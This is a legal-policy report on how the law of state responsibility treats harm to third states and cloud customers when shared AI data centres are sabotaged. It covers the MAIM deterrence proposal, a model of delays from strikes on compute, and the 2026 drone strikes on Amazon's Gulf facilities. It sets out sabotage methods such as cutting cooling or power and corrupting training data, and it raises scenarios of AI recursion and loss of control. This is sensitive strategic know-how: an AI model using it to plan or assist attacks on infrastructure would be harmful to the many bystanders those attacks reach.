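# Harm to third states and cloud customers when shared AI compute is sabotaged

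## What shared AI compute is and how the law treats harm to outsiders

Shared AI compute is the chips and servers, in one facility or network, that several unrelated customers use at the same time. AI developers often rent the machines they train on from companies that usually have other customers too. So a state that disables a data centre to slow a rival's AI programme may also cut off foreign companies, other governments and ordinary people who have no part in the rivalry. The law of state responsibility governs this harm. It sets the general rules on when a state has broken international law, what excuses the breach and what the state then owes. Lawyers developed most of it in disputes over ships, dams and trade, so applying it to data centres takes some care.

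In a hypothetical case, one country's leading AI developer has leased two of the several large halls on a data-centre campus at the edge of a city, and is training its next model there. A rival government decides to stop the training run. The neighbouring halls share the same power supply and cooling plant. In them, a foreign bank runs its payment system, a hospital group from another country keeps its patient records, and a few dozen start-ups host their products.

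The acting state is the government that carries out the sabotage, and the target state is the one whose AI development it wants to slow. Every other state is a third state, including the home countries of the bank and the hospital group. The host state is where the campus stands. It may be the target state or a third state whose only involvement was selling land and electricity. Tenants are customers that rent capacity in a shared data centre, in this case the bank, the hospital group, the start-ups and the AI developer.

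The acting state may have a good legal defence against the target state but none against the host state or the bank's home government. Even if the sabotage is legally indefensible towards the target state, the bank may have no legal claim of its own.

### The layers and who owns them

A data centre of this kind has at least five layers. A chip maker supplies the processors. Someone owns the building, with its power connection and cooling plant. A cloud operator runs the servers and sells time on them to tenants. End users, such as bank customers, patients and people typing into a chatbot, depend on what the tenants run.

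One company can hold several of these layers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns and operates its own data centres, according to an account of the Gulf market by the digital-rights group SMEX. But many local firms in that market offer "colocation", renting out floor space, power and connectivity to customers who bring their own servers. The chips may also belong to a company other than the one using them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports that Oracle owns the AI chips at a site under construction in New Mexico and OpenAI uses them.

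Each layer can belong to a different state. For Stargate UAE, an AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) lists the Emirati firm G42 as the builder, OpenAI and Oracle as the operators, Nvidia as the chip supplier, Cisco as the networking supplier, and Japan's SoftBank as a further partner. In the same announcement, Oracle's Larry Ellison said the cluster would let every government agency and commercial institution in the Emirates connect its data to advanced models. To a state that wanted to slow American AI, the cluster would be a rival's compute, but it would be on a third state's soil and serve that third state's own ministries. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video presenting the site as a potential target, and planners now expect to spread most of the wider campus over several locations, according to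 *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

In one Indonesian deal, the tenant is a Chinese developer. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, with 2,304 processors, from the US-based seller Aivres for about $100 million. Aivres had already found Indosat a customer for them, a Chinese start-up called INF Tech whose founder is an American citizen. Fortune (2026) reported that Indosat already has banking and mining customers on a separate cluster of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The banks and INF Tech are therefore on different machines, but both depend on Indosat, and an attack on its own systems could reach both.

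Arrangements like this seem to be fairly common in South-East Asia, though much of the evidence is second-hand. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a digest of a Financial Times story, says a British company is leasing computing power to ByteDance and Tencent, with Tencent due to use 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Satariano and Wu (2026) found in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that American and Chinese technology giants are putting billions of dollars into very large data centres in Malaysia. In 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, people in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run the finished models at home. The same article reports an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the Chinese developer Moonshot had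 trained on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is right, a state that wanted to stop the training run would have had to act against machines in Thailand, a country with no part in the dispute.

The pattern may not keep growing. The United States has since restricted exports of AI chips to some South-East Asian countries, and Nvidia has told local partners that shipments are on hold for now, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. But developers also share compute within China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 facilities there across over 60 operators, and reports that the largest single tenant leases about a fifth of national capacity. An AI developer in the target state is quite likely to rent capacity at home as well.

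### Regions, zones and tenants

How far the damage spreads depends on how a cloud provider lays out its machines. Amazon's terms for this layout are the most widely known. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location where the company has several availability zones, and an availability zone as one or more separate data centres with their own power, networking and connectivity. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, which is close enough to synchronise copies of data within a few milliseconds, but a single fire or flood should not disable two of them.

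The design is meant to contain failures. Generators and cooling equipment, the usual common points of failure, serve only one zone, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*, and the company staggers software updates so that a bad one does not hit every zone at once. Tenants that pay to run their work in several zones have a fair chance of surviving the loss of one, but those in a single zone all depend on the same generators and cooling equipment.

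Within a zone, different customers' work may run on the same machines, not only in neighbouring halls. Cloud providers pool their machines among many customers, an arrangement known as multi-tenancy. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the American standards institute, gives the standard definition, in which the provider assigns and reassigns physical and virtual resources as demand changes. The customer generally does not know exactly where its work runs, though it may be able to choose a country or a data centre. The hospital group's records might be on one server in the morning and another by evening.

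The acting state will seldom have a full list of who is using the machines at a given moment, since the tenants themselves may not know where their workloads are running. But it can hardly claim that it expected no one else to be there.

Mell and Grance also separate the cloud into a physical layer of servers, storage and network equipment, and an "abstraction layer" of software on top. On pooled machines, the boundary between tenants exists mainly in that software. Both layers depend on electricity and cooling. Cutting the power to a hall stops every tenant's work there, because the AI developer's machines have no separate supply. Damage also tends to spread. After drones hit Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, the company reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery, and further damage from the water used to put out fires.

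An act at the software level can sometimes affect fewer customers. If it reaches only one customer's account or job, the others may never notice. But many customers also share the operator's management software, and interference with that could spread as widely as a power cut. Large training runs often occupy whole racks that nobody else uses, like the 32 in Indonesia, so the developer's chips may be physically separate from the bank's even where the two share power and cooling.

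### One act, several legal relationships

International law has no general offence of sabotaging a data centre, so whether a state acts unlawfully by doing so depends on its specific obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles) in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 12, an act breaches an obligation when it does not conform to what that obligation requires. Both articles appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

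So a lawyer looking at the campus would first ask what duties the acting state owed, and to whom. It probably owed the target state a duty not to intervene in its affairs. If the campus is in a third state, the acting state also owed that state a duty to respect its territory, although governments disagree about when a purely remote operation breaches that duty. The acting state may have had an investment treaty with the bank's home country but no relevant treaty with the hospital group's. In that case, one power cut could breach separate obligations to the target state, the host state and the bank's home country, but perhaps none to the hospital group's.

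The excuses also apply state by state. The ILC Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", in which conduct that would normally be a breach is not wrongful. Consent is the simplest. If the host state secretly agrees to the sabotage, Article 20 removes the wrong towards that state, within the limits of what it agreed to, but does not excuse the acting state towards anybody else.

A countermeasure is the excuse that fits sabotage short of armed force most naturally. It is a breach committed in answer to an earlier breach, to make the first wrongdoer stop and repair what it did. Three provisions set its outline:

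- Under Article 22, an act that breaks an obligation towards another state is excused only "if and to the extent that" it is a countermeasure against that same state.
- Under Article 49(1), an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the earlier wrong, and only to induce it to meet its obligations to stop and make reparation. Article 49(2) limits them to "the non-performance for the time being of international obligations" that the injured state owes to the responsible one.
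- Under Article 50(1)(a), countermeasures may not affect "the obligation to refrain from the threat or use of force" in the UN Charter.

These provisions carry a good deal of authority, though some points are disputed. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, treats the ILC Articles as the main point of reference for customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. She records that several governments objected to particular conditions during the drafting. The United States thought most of the conditions, apart from necessity and proportionality, were "far from clear".

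### Why a countermeasure excuses so little

The Commission published a commentary with the Articles. It includes two paragraphs on Article 49 that deal almost exactly with the bystander's position. *Countermeasures* reprints them alongside later decisions that cite them.

Under paragraph 4, if a countermeasure also breaches an obligation that the acting state owes a third state, "the wrongfulness of the measure is not precluded as against the third State". The Commission called the effect of a countermeasure "relative" because it changes the legal position only between the injured state and the state that wronged it. In the campus case, the target state's earlier misconduct does not excuse the acting state's breach of an obligation to the host state, which did nothing wrong.

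Paragraph 5 concerns those who are harmed but have no right at stake. For example, a state may suspend transit rights as a countermeasure, so that other parties also lose their passage. The Commission wrote that "If they have no individual rights in the matter they cannot complain." In its second example, the suspension of a trade agreement costs companies business and bankrupts one or more of them. The Commission thought such collateral effects "cannot be entirely avoided" and treated a bankrupt company as having no claim.

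Together, the paragraphs distinguish between outsiders who have a right, meaning a legal claim they can hold against the acting state, and those who have only an interest, meaning a benefit they can lose without any such claim. The distinction has little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. A third state can hold the acting state responsible for breaching a modest treaty right even if the damage was small, while a start-up that loses its whole business may have no standing to object. Rights and interests are hard to tell apart where an investment treaty protects foreign companies, and tribunals hearing claims over a Mexican sweetener tax later disagreed about the distinction.

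The commentary on Article 22 draws the same distinction. The International Law Commission (2007) explained that consequential effects on third parties do not invalidate a countermeasure so long as they involve no "independent breach" of an obligation to those parties. It quoted the *Cysne* award of 1930, between Portugal and Germany, in which the arbitrators accepted that legitimate reprisals may hurt the nationals of an innocent state. They described that harm as indirect and unintentional, and said the state taking reprisals would always try to avoid or limit it. This description is more demanding than the bankruptcy example. A state that cuts the power to a whole campus, when it could have stopped one tenant's job, has not obviously tried to limit the harm. Still, the arbitrators were describing what states do in practice, and one sentence in an award about wartime reprisals is weak support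 for a firm duty of care towards foreign tenants.

Dias applies the rule to cyber operations. She argues that if a state is using a privately owned server to commit a wrong, a countermeasure may disable that server, and the owner's loss is incidental. She adds that some effects on third parties may be so remote or unforeseeable that the acting state did not legally cause them, in which case it may not have breached its obligation to those parties. This second argument looks weak for the bank and the hospital group, because they share the power supply that the acting state chose to cut, and losing service is an obvious result of cutting it.

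The hospital group's patients may be better protected than the bank. Article 50(1)(b) also bars countermeasures from affecting obligations to protect fundamental human rights, and Dias accepts incidental harm only if Article 50 is respected. If an outage kills patients, the acting state cannot defend itself by saying it was only putting pressure on a rival. It is harder to say whether the state owed human rights obligations to patients in another country at all, and states disagree widely on this.

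The choice of method also affects the acting state's case against the target itself. Article 49(3) requires countermeasures, as far as possible, to allow the acting state to resume performing its obligations later. The Commission did not make this absolute, since some effects cannot be undone, but it warned that irreparable damage could amount to punishment rather than a countermeasure. Pausing a training run is therefore easier to defend than burning out the chips, and it is also more likely to spare others who share the compute.

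### Necessity and compensation

Article 25 provides a different plea, necessity, for a state that breaks an obligation because this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Necessity does not depend on earlier wrongdoing, so unlike a countermeasure, it can in principle excuse a breach towards an innocent third state. The conditions are strict, though, and the plea fails if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, a limit that is directly relevant to the Danube dams case.

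Under Article 27(b), a state's reliance on an excuse leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". Material loss is narrower than the damage a state must repair after a wrongful act. The Commission included the clause because a state might otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests "onto an innocent third State". It did not specify when compensation is due, and lawyers still dispute whether the clause creates a duty to pay or merely avoids ruling one out.

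### Two limits

Armed force can never be a countermeasure under Article 50(1)(a), as the Commission's commentary makes explicit. A missile strike on a data centre therefore needs another justification, in practice self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council, and the laws of war also apply once an armed conflict is under way. Article 21 excuses lawful self-defence as regards the attacking state, but the Commission expressly left open its effect on third states. Necessity cannot justify breaking the ban on aggression, because that ban is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that allow no exceptions, and Article 26 prevents necessity from excusing a breach of such a norm.

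The other limit is that a state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of a duty the target state owed it. No general rule of international law forbids a country to train a powerful AI model. Dias is clear that states may not take countermeasures in anticipation, so fear of what the model might do later is not enough. Breaking another country's export rules would not be enough by itself, either. If Moonshot did evade American chip controls in Thailand, that would be a matter of American law and of one company's conduct. It would be a wrong by China only if the conduct was attributable to the Chinese state and breached an obligation China owed to the United States.

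The target state might have committed a real prior wrong, such as breaking an AI treaty, if one existed, or mounting an unlawful cyber operation of its own. But the acting state's belief that a wrong occurred is not enough. Under the Commission's commentary, the acting state bears the risk of error and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if it misreads the law or the facts. From here on, this report assumes for argument's sake that the target state has committed an earlier wrong against the acting state. Without that assumption, the plea of countermeasures would fail towards everybody, and the position of outsiders would not arise as a separate issue.

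With it, the same three questions apply to every case:

1. **Did the acting state owe this outsider a duty?** The outsider may be a host state, a foreign government renting servers, a company or a patient, and the answer can differ for each. Where there was no duty, there was no breach, however large the loss.
2. **If it broke that duty, does anything excuse the breach towards this outsider?** An earlier wrong by the target state does not. Necessity might, and so might the outsider's own consent.
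3. **Must the acting state pay?** For a breach without an excuse it owes full reparation. For an excused breach it may owe compensation for material loss under Article 27(b), depending on how one reads that clause. For losses that breached no duty, the ILC Articles provide no claim at all.

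## The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects (2025)

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper predicting that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The rival government in the campus example acts roughly as they expect governments to act.

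The paper is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell which it was mainly meant to be. A lawyer has to distinguish them, because an accurate forecast that states will do something does not permit them to do it.

### Why states would do it

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If only one state had such a system, it could develop weapons much faster than its rivals and might find a way around their nuclear deterrents. No rival would trust its promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry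 out AI research with no people involved and a small lead grows into a large one. The state running the recursion might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies too.

Frontier training is also vulnerable because it needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and chips whose supply chains a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that rivals have a motive and the opportunity to sabotage it. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", so threatening sabotage is closer to self-defence than to aggression.

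That claim goes much too far as a statement of current law. Self-defence requires an armed attack that is under way or imminent, and training even an alarming model is not an armed attack. The proposal does not fit countermeasures well either, because they must respond to a breach and Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-empting a threat. The danger of a catastrophe fits better under necessity.

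Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who carried it out. This is especially bad for outsiders, who need to show who was responsible when they seek compensation. If the operation stays secret, an outsider such as a bank has a loss and no state to claim against, whatever the rules on countermeasures provide.

### Who would be hit at each step

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the options as an escalation ladder. It runs from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on targets such as cooling and power. Physical strikes on data centres are a last resort, and broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI come after them.

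Espionage does not deprive the other tenants of service, but it may still wrong the host state. The African Union's common position, which Kurosaki (2026) discusses in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, is that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful. A host state that takes this view could object to espionage in the operator's network even if no customer's service was disrupted.

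A corrupted training run mainly hurts the developer. If the intruder stays inside the developer's own job, the bank and the hospital group may never know. But covert sabotage works best when it goes unnoticed, and an unaware developer may release the faulty model to customers worldwide. Corrupted data could spread further, because several developers may train on the same public datasets. Foreign companies that built products on the model would suffer a loss, but it is hard to identify an obligation that the acting state owed their governments regarding the quality of a commercial chatbot.

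Disabling a data centre's cooling plant harms every tenant in the building. If the attack targets a nearby power station instead, it also harms the households and clinics on the same grid. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists electricity and water, which towns also need, among the points where one state could degrade another's AI, along with chips, datasets and skilled staff.

When a data centre burns down, customers without copies elsewhere can lose their data permanently. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes how a 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French provider OVHcloud took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. The fire involved only one site, which had not been targeted for its importance to AI.

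A strike on a chip factory would affect the most people, but more slowly. No one would lose service immediately, but every company that expected to buy or rent the factory's chips would have to wait or go without, including companies with no connection to the target state. Most of these companies would lose an interest that no legal right protects. The chip makers' own position is a separate matter. The host state would have a stronger claim, but governments disagree on whether Taiwan, which hosts the most advanced factories, is a state.

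### What the authors propose to limit the damage

To limit collateral harm, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building the largest AI data centres in remote places, much as the nuclear powers put missile silos away from cities, so that a strike would not kill people nearby. They also want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from acceptable uses such as consumer services, with inspections to help tell the two apart. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant rivals to accept inspections.

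Building a data center in a remote area does not protect its cloud customers from outages caused by sabotage. If a bank's payment system runs on the sabotaged servers, it goes down wherever they are located. The remote site may also be in a third state.

Distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary services can protect the services if the two occupy different sites. On a campus that houses both, an attacker who has correctly identified the dangerous project must still address the harm to other customers, such as a hospital group. An article in Lawfare describes the same problem with military data in commercial clouds. Even a developer's own machines have mixed uses. A 2026 model of strikes on AI compute assumes that the leading developer uses 37% of its most advanced capacity to serve customers.

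Inspections could help more, because inspectors who can establish what a cluster is doing could presumably also find out who else relies on it and warn them. But under the proposal, inspections are meant to help a state decide whether sabotage is justified. They may also come too late. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, calls the plan circular because a state needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by threatening to punish a crossing it cannot yet see.

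These measures would protect people who live nearby and some everyday services. Neither the measures nor the reply to critics addresses foreign tenants as such, third states or compensation. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI facilities in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, since deterrence depends on the projects staying vulnerable. This advice could leave tenants worse off, because everyone who shares a facility would stay vulnerable too.

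Wildeford and Delaney briefly mention that states could agree to make AI development infrastructure more specialised, which would do more to protect cloud tenants. If training runs had their own buildings, power and cooling, an attacker could stop one without also disrupting a bank's cloud services.

### How much a state would have to destroy

The 2026 model gives a rough idea of the scale. It sets a fixed threshold for the "effective compute" (raw computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) that a dangerous system would need. It then projects how much computing power the United States and China will have, with algorithms improving faster when researchers have more of it. Finally, it removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the defender reaches the threshold.

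Destroying between half and nine-tenths of a country's existing AI compute makes little difference, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the last. Destroying the leading chip and packaging plants gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker acts early, because by the time anyone has evidence of a dangerous model, most of the chips it needs are already in place. Attacking data centres and factories together makes the effect last longer. The most effective campaign in the model also destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month.

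The proposal's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. To cause a delay of several years, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, some of which might need several strikes.

The model behind these figures makes the debatable assumption that the defender keeps building at the planned pace whatever happens. Investors and insurers might well refuse to back new data centres after the first strikes, and the delay would then be longer unless the government stepped in. The model covers only physical destruction, so it cannot show whether cyber operations would work better.

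Other critics reach a similar conclusion without a model. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without big data centres. An attacker would then have to search for the training across many smaller sites, which may host more uninvolved tenants.

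The breadth of the proposal matters legally because the excuses apply one state at a time. Suppose a plan covers thirty sites, each serving companies from ten third states. That gives three hundred combinations of site and home state to check, before counting the host states. The number of actual breaches would be much smaller, because many of the companies would have lost only an interest rather than a right. Even so, adding sites, repeating attacks and including factories each make sabotage more effective but also add to the number of governments that may have a claim.

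Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a small disruption shows the rival that others object and are prepared to go further. A state with that aim could target a training run on machines that nobody else uses, which would harm few outsiders. So not every act of sabotage has to be broad. But such a warning works only if the rival believes that something worse will follow, and what follows is likely to be broader.

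### When the target state takes the surviving machines

In the model, the defender can recover much of what it lost by taking compute away from everyone else in the country. Under the model's assumptions, the government gives the leading developer nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and of any built later, and the developer uses it all for AI research. This nearly offsets the combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading developer may end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

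If the government seizes the surviving compute, this could be worse for tenants than the strikes. Most of the tenants who lose their machines to the seizure would be using data centers that the attack didn't hit. If the attack destroys half of a country's AI compute and the government then takes nine-tenths of the rest, everybody else is left with 5% of the original total.

Their loss comes from the target state's own act, so the target state is the more obvious party to claim against. A foreign company might have a case against it if the company's home country has an investment treaty that protects it from uncompensated seizure. The acting state would say that it did not cause the loss. Its argument that some effects are too remote looked weak for the bank on a shared power supply. The argument is stronger here, because another government's decision came between the sabotage and the loss,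 but it is not conclusive. The model's author thinks it extremely likely that governments would respond to a major attack in this way, and an acting state that planned on the same assumption could hardly claim to be surprised.

The target state can commandeer servers only where it has control. It cannot simply take over those in Malaysia or the Emirates, so customers who use them face a smaller risk of seizure, but the host state may have been drawn into a dispute between other states.

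### Moving the threat earlier

MIRI agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states are unlikely to do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence, but thinks their trigger comes too late, because an intelligence recursion might move too fast for anyone to react and may look like ordinary software development until the last moment. MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in large data centres.

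MIRI's version changes who is at risk, because a data centre could become a target for its size rather than, as in the original proposal, for what one tenant is doing in it. A large commercial cloud full of banks and retailers might qualify. If the line is at chip production, everyone who buys advanced chips is exposed. But an early line might let a state act while a building is still under construction and has no tenants, when sabotage would do outsiders about the least harm.

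MIRI also raises the more worrying possibility that states might get around the circular problem with inspections by threatening AI projects that are not dangerous, or assets unrelated to AI, to force a rival to admit inspectors. MIRI describes this tactic as apparently unprecedented and says it needs further research. If a foreign company owned the asset, the acting state would struggle to describe the company's loss as incidental, since damaging the asset would be the aim.

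A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong, and a breach of a treaty could in principle be that wrong. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2023 article for TIME, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that never joined would not breach it by training a model. An airstrike could not be a countermeasure in any case.

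### Whether precise sabotage breaks any rule

The discussion so far concerns sabotage that needs a legal excuse, but Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argue that some sabotage needs none. In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), they consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI, though they do not advocate doing so. They conclude that carefully designed cyber tools might slow China down without crossing any legal threshold.

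*Attacking Big Data*, a summary for the Lieber Institute, sets out the legal argument. International law has no rule against sabotage as such, just as it has none against espionage, and corrupting data is unlikely to count as a use of force. The remaining constraint is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide for itself. According to the summary, whether an operation is coercive depends on the outcome the acting state intends. It may be coercive if the state means to dictate China's choices or take away a protected power, but perhaps not if it only makes a research project go less well. The summary favors deciding each case on its facts and admits that there is little state practice to go on.

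They apply the same standards to China's own conduct. Developing AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so it seldom justifies countermeasures. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, which treats the rival's project itself as the provocation.

The reasoning is fairly sound for an operation that changes only one developer's data, even on rented machines. The other tenants keep their service, and there may be no loss for anyone to complain about. But an operation is not precise if it spreads into the operator's management software or cuts power or cooling to a shared hall.

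The rule against intervention also protects outsiders less than it protects the target. If the test is whether the acting state intended to coerce the state making the claim, a host state or the home government of an affected bank will rarely meet it, even if it suffers more than the target. These states would do better to rely on sovereignty, the duty to respect another state's territory.

Whether that duty exists as a separate rule online is disputed. Kurosaki sorts governments into three groups:

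- France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access as a breach. For them, Corn and Jensen's precise operation is already unlawful towards the host state when the intruder enters.
- Most Western governments accept the rule but require physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. So does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.
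- Britain does not accept that such a rule yet exists, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the first group's position, although he accepts that a majority of governments is not enough to settle the matter.

Sharing makes the biggest difference for the second group. A poisoned model may run normally for months, so its developer's host state would struggle to show a loss of functionality, whereas an outage in a bank's payment system is much easier to prove. If the tenant is a ministry, as some will be at the Abu Dhabi cluster, the host state can also point to interference with government. The bank's home government is in a weaker position because the damaged servers are not on its territory, though it might argue that failed payments at home count as an effect there.

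Corn and Jensen's view of AI research then becomes a problem for the acting state. If the target's research was not a prior wrongful act, the acting state can only argue that it broke no rule. For a host state in Kurosaki's second group, an outage in a neighbouring data hall is enough to defeat that argument.

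## The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres (2026)

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run cloud services on a global scale.

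Iran said the machines supported the American military, so the United States was the target state and the Emirates and Bahrain were the host states. Although Iran was not trying to stop a training run, the effect on everyone else who rented the machines was much as it would be in the campus example.

### Which services failed, and for how long

Abuwasel counts three buildings hit by the drones. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* counts two, because the drone in Bahrain reportedly came down near the building. It is unclear whether that drone missed or was aimed at something else. The difference matters legally, since damage from a drone that lands nearby may be incidental to an attack on another target.

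Abuwasel reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirates region and one in its Bahrain region. The distance between zones does not protect them against several drones on the same morning, and some customers that had paid to spread their work over two zones would have lost both.

Three large banks reported outages: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. So did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the ride-hailing app Careem, and Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. The list is a minimum because it includes only firms that reported a problem. Abuwasel adds that many of the affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know their work ran through the region.

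Recovery was slow and is still incomplete. Service in the Emirates remained disrupted on 11 March. On 15 September, Amazon announced that in one of the three Emirates zones it could not restore resources and data that were stored nowhere else (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update on restoring services "in the coming months".

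Some tenants could not easily have kept a copy abroad. Gulf governments require certain public-sector data to stay in the country, and Abuwasel points out that the requirement also applies to contractors bidding for government work. A company that complied by keeping its backups in the same region could lose both the original and the copy, but moving the data abroad in an emergency might break the law.

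### The later strikes

Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that its crews had fought a fire at the site, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attacks, said it had "destroyed" the Bahrain data centre with cruise missiles. Amazon's public status page did not confirm the attack, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). However, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that satellite images showed extensive damage. An unverified event log, METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026), records another hit three days later on what the IRGC called the remnants.

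Opinio Juris reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. CNN mentions only one data centre hit in Iran, and counts at least five hit across the region by August. The IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites it meant to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Iranian attacks on Bahrain continued into the autumn. On 17 November, drones targeted an American military radar there, as Abdallah and Choukeir (2026) reported in *Iran attacks US military radar system in Bahrain with drones*.

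### What the host states have demanded

Ten days after the first strikes, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817* (2026) condemned Iran's attacks on the territory of seven states, including the Emirates and Bahrain, and determined that they breached international law. It deplored the deliberate targeting of critical civilian infrastructure but did not name data centres, and it ordered no reparation. It passed by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a misuse of the Council, and The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* notes that it does not mention the American and Israeli strikes.

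The UN Human Rights Council went further on reparation later in March, when it adopted without a vote a resolution demanding that Iran make "full, adequate, effective and prompt reparation" for the damage, according to UN Geneva (2026). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs described this as reparation to all victims, which could include a foreign company with servers in Dubai. The resolution supports a claim but does not create one, because the Council cannot bind states.

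In November the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which represents six Gulf monarchies, took the demand for compensation to the Security Council. The GCC's secretary-general, Jasem Albudaiwi, said Iran had launched more than 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states and must pay in full. He also wanted any future agreement with Tehran to address Gulf security concerns, as Massoud (2026) reported in *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*.

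Iran refused two days later. Xinhua's *Iran rejects Gulf states' compensation demands* (2026) quotes Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei as saying that countries that let the "aggressors" use their territory cannot demand reparations, and that Iran is the one owed them.

No government appears to have made a separate claim for the data centres. Bahrain wrote to the Security Council in May about damage to a petrochemical plant, according to News Made Clear's *Gulf states call on Iran to make reparations for attacks* (2026), an article produced largely by AI. The GCC's general demand for reparations would cover Amazon's buildings, but it is unclear whether it includes tenants' losses.

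### Whether the buildings were military objectives

Attacking with exploding drones is a use of armed force, so the strikes could not be countermeasures, whatever the United States had done first. Two other bodies of law apply. The first governs whether a state may use force at all, including in self-defence. The second, the law of armed conflict, governs what a state may attack once fighting has begun, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A strike can therefore comply with every targeting rule and still be an unlawful use of force against the country where it lands.

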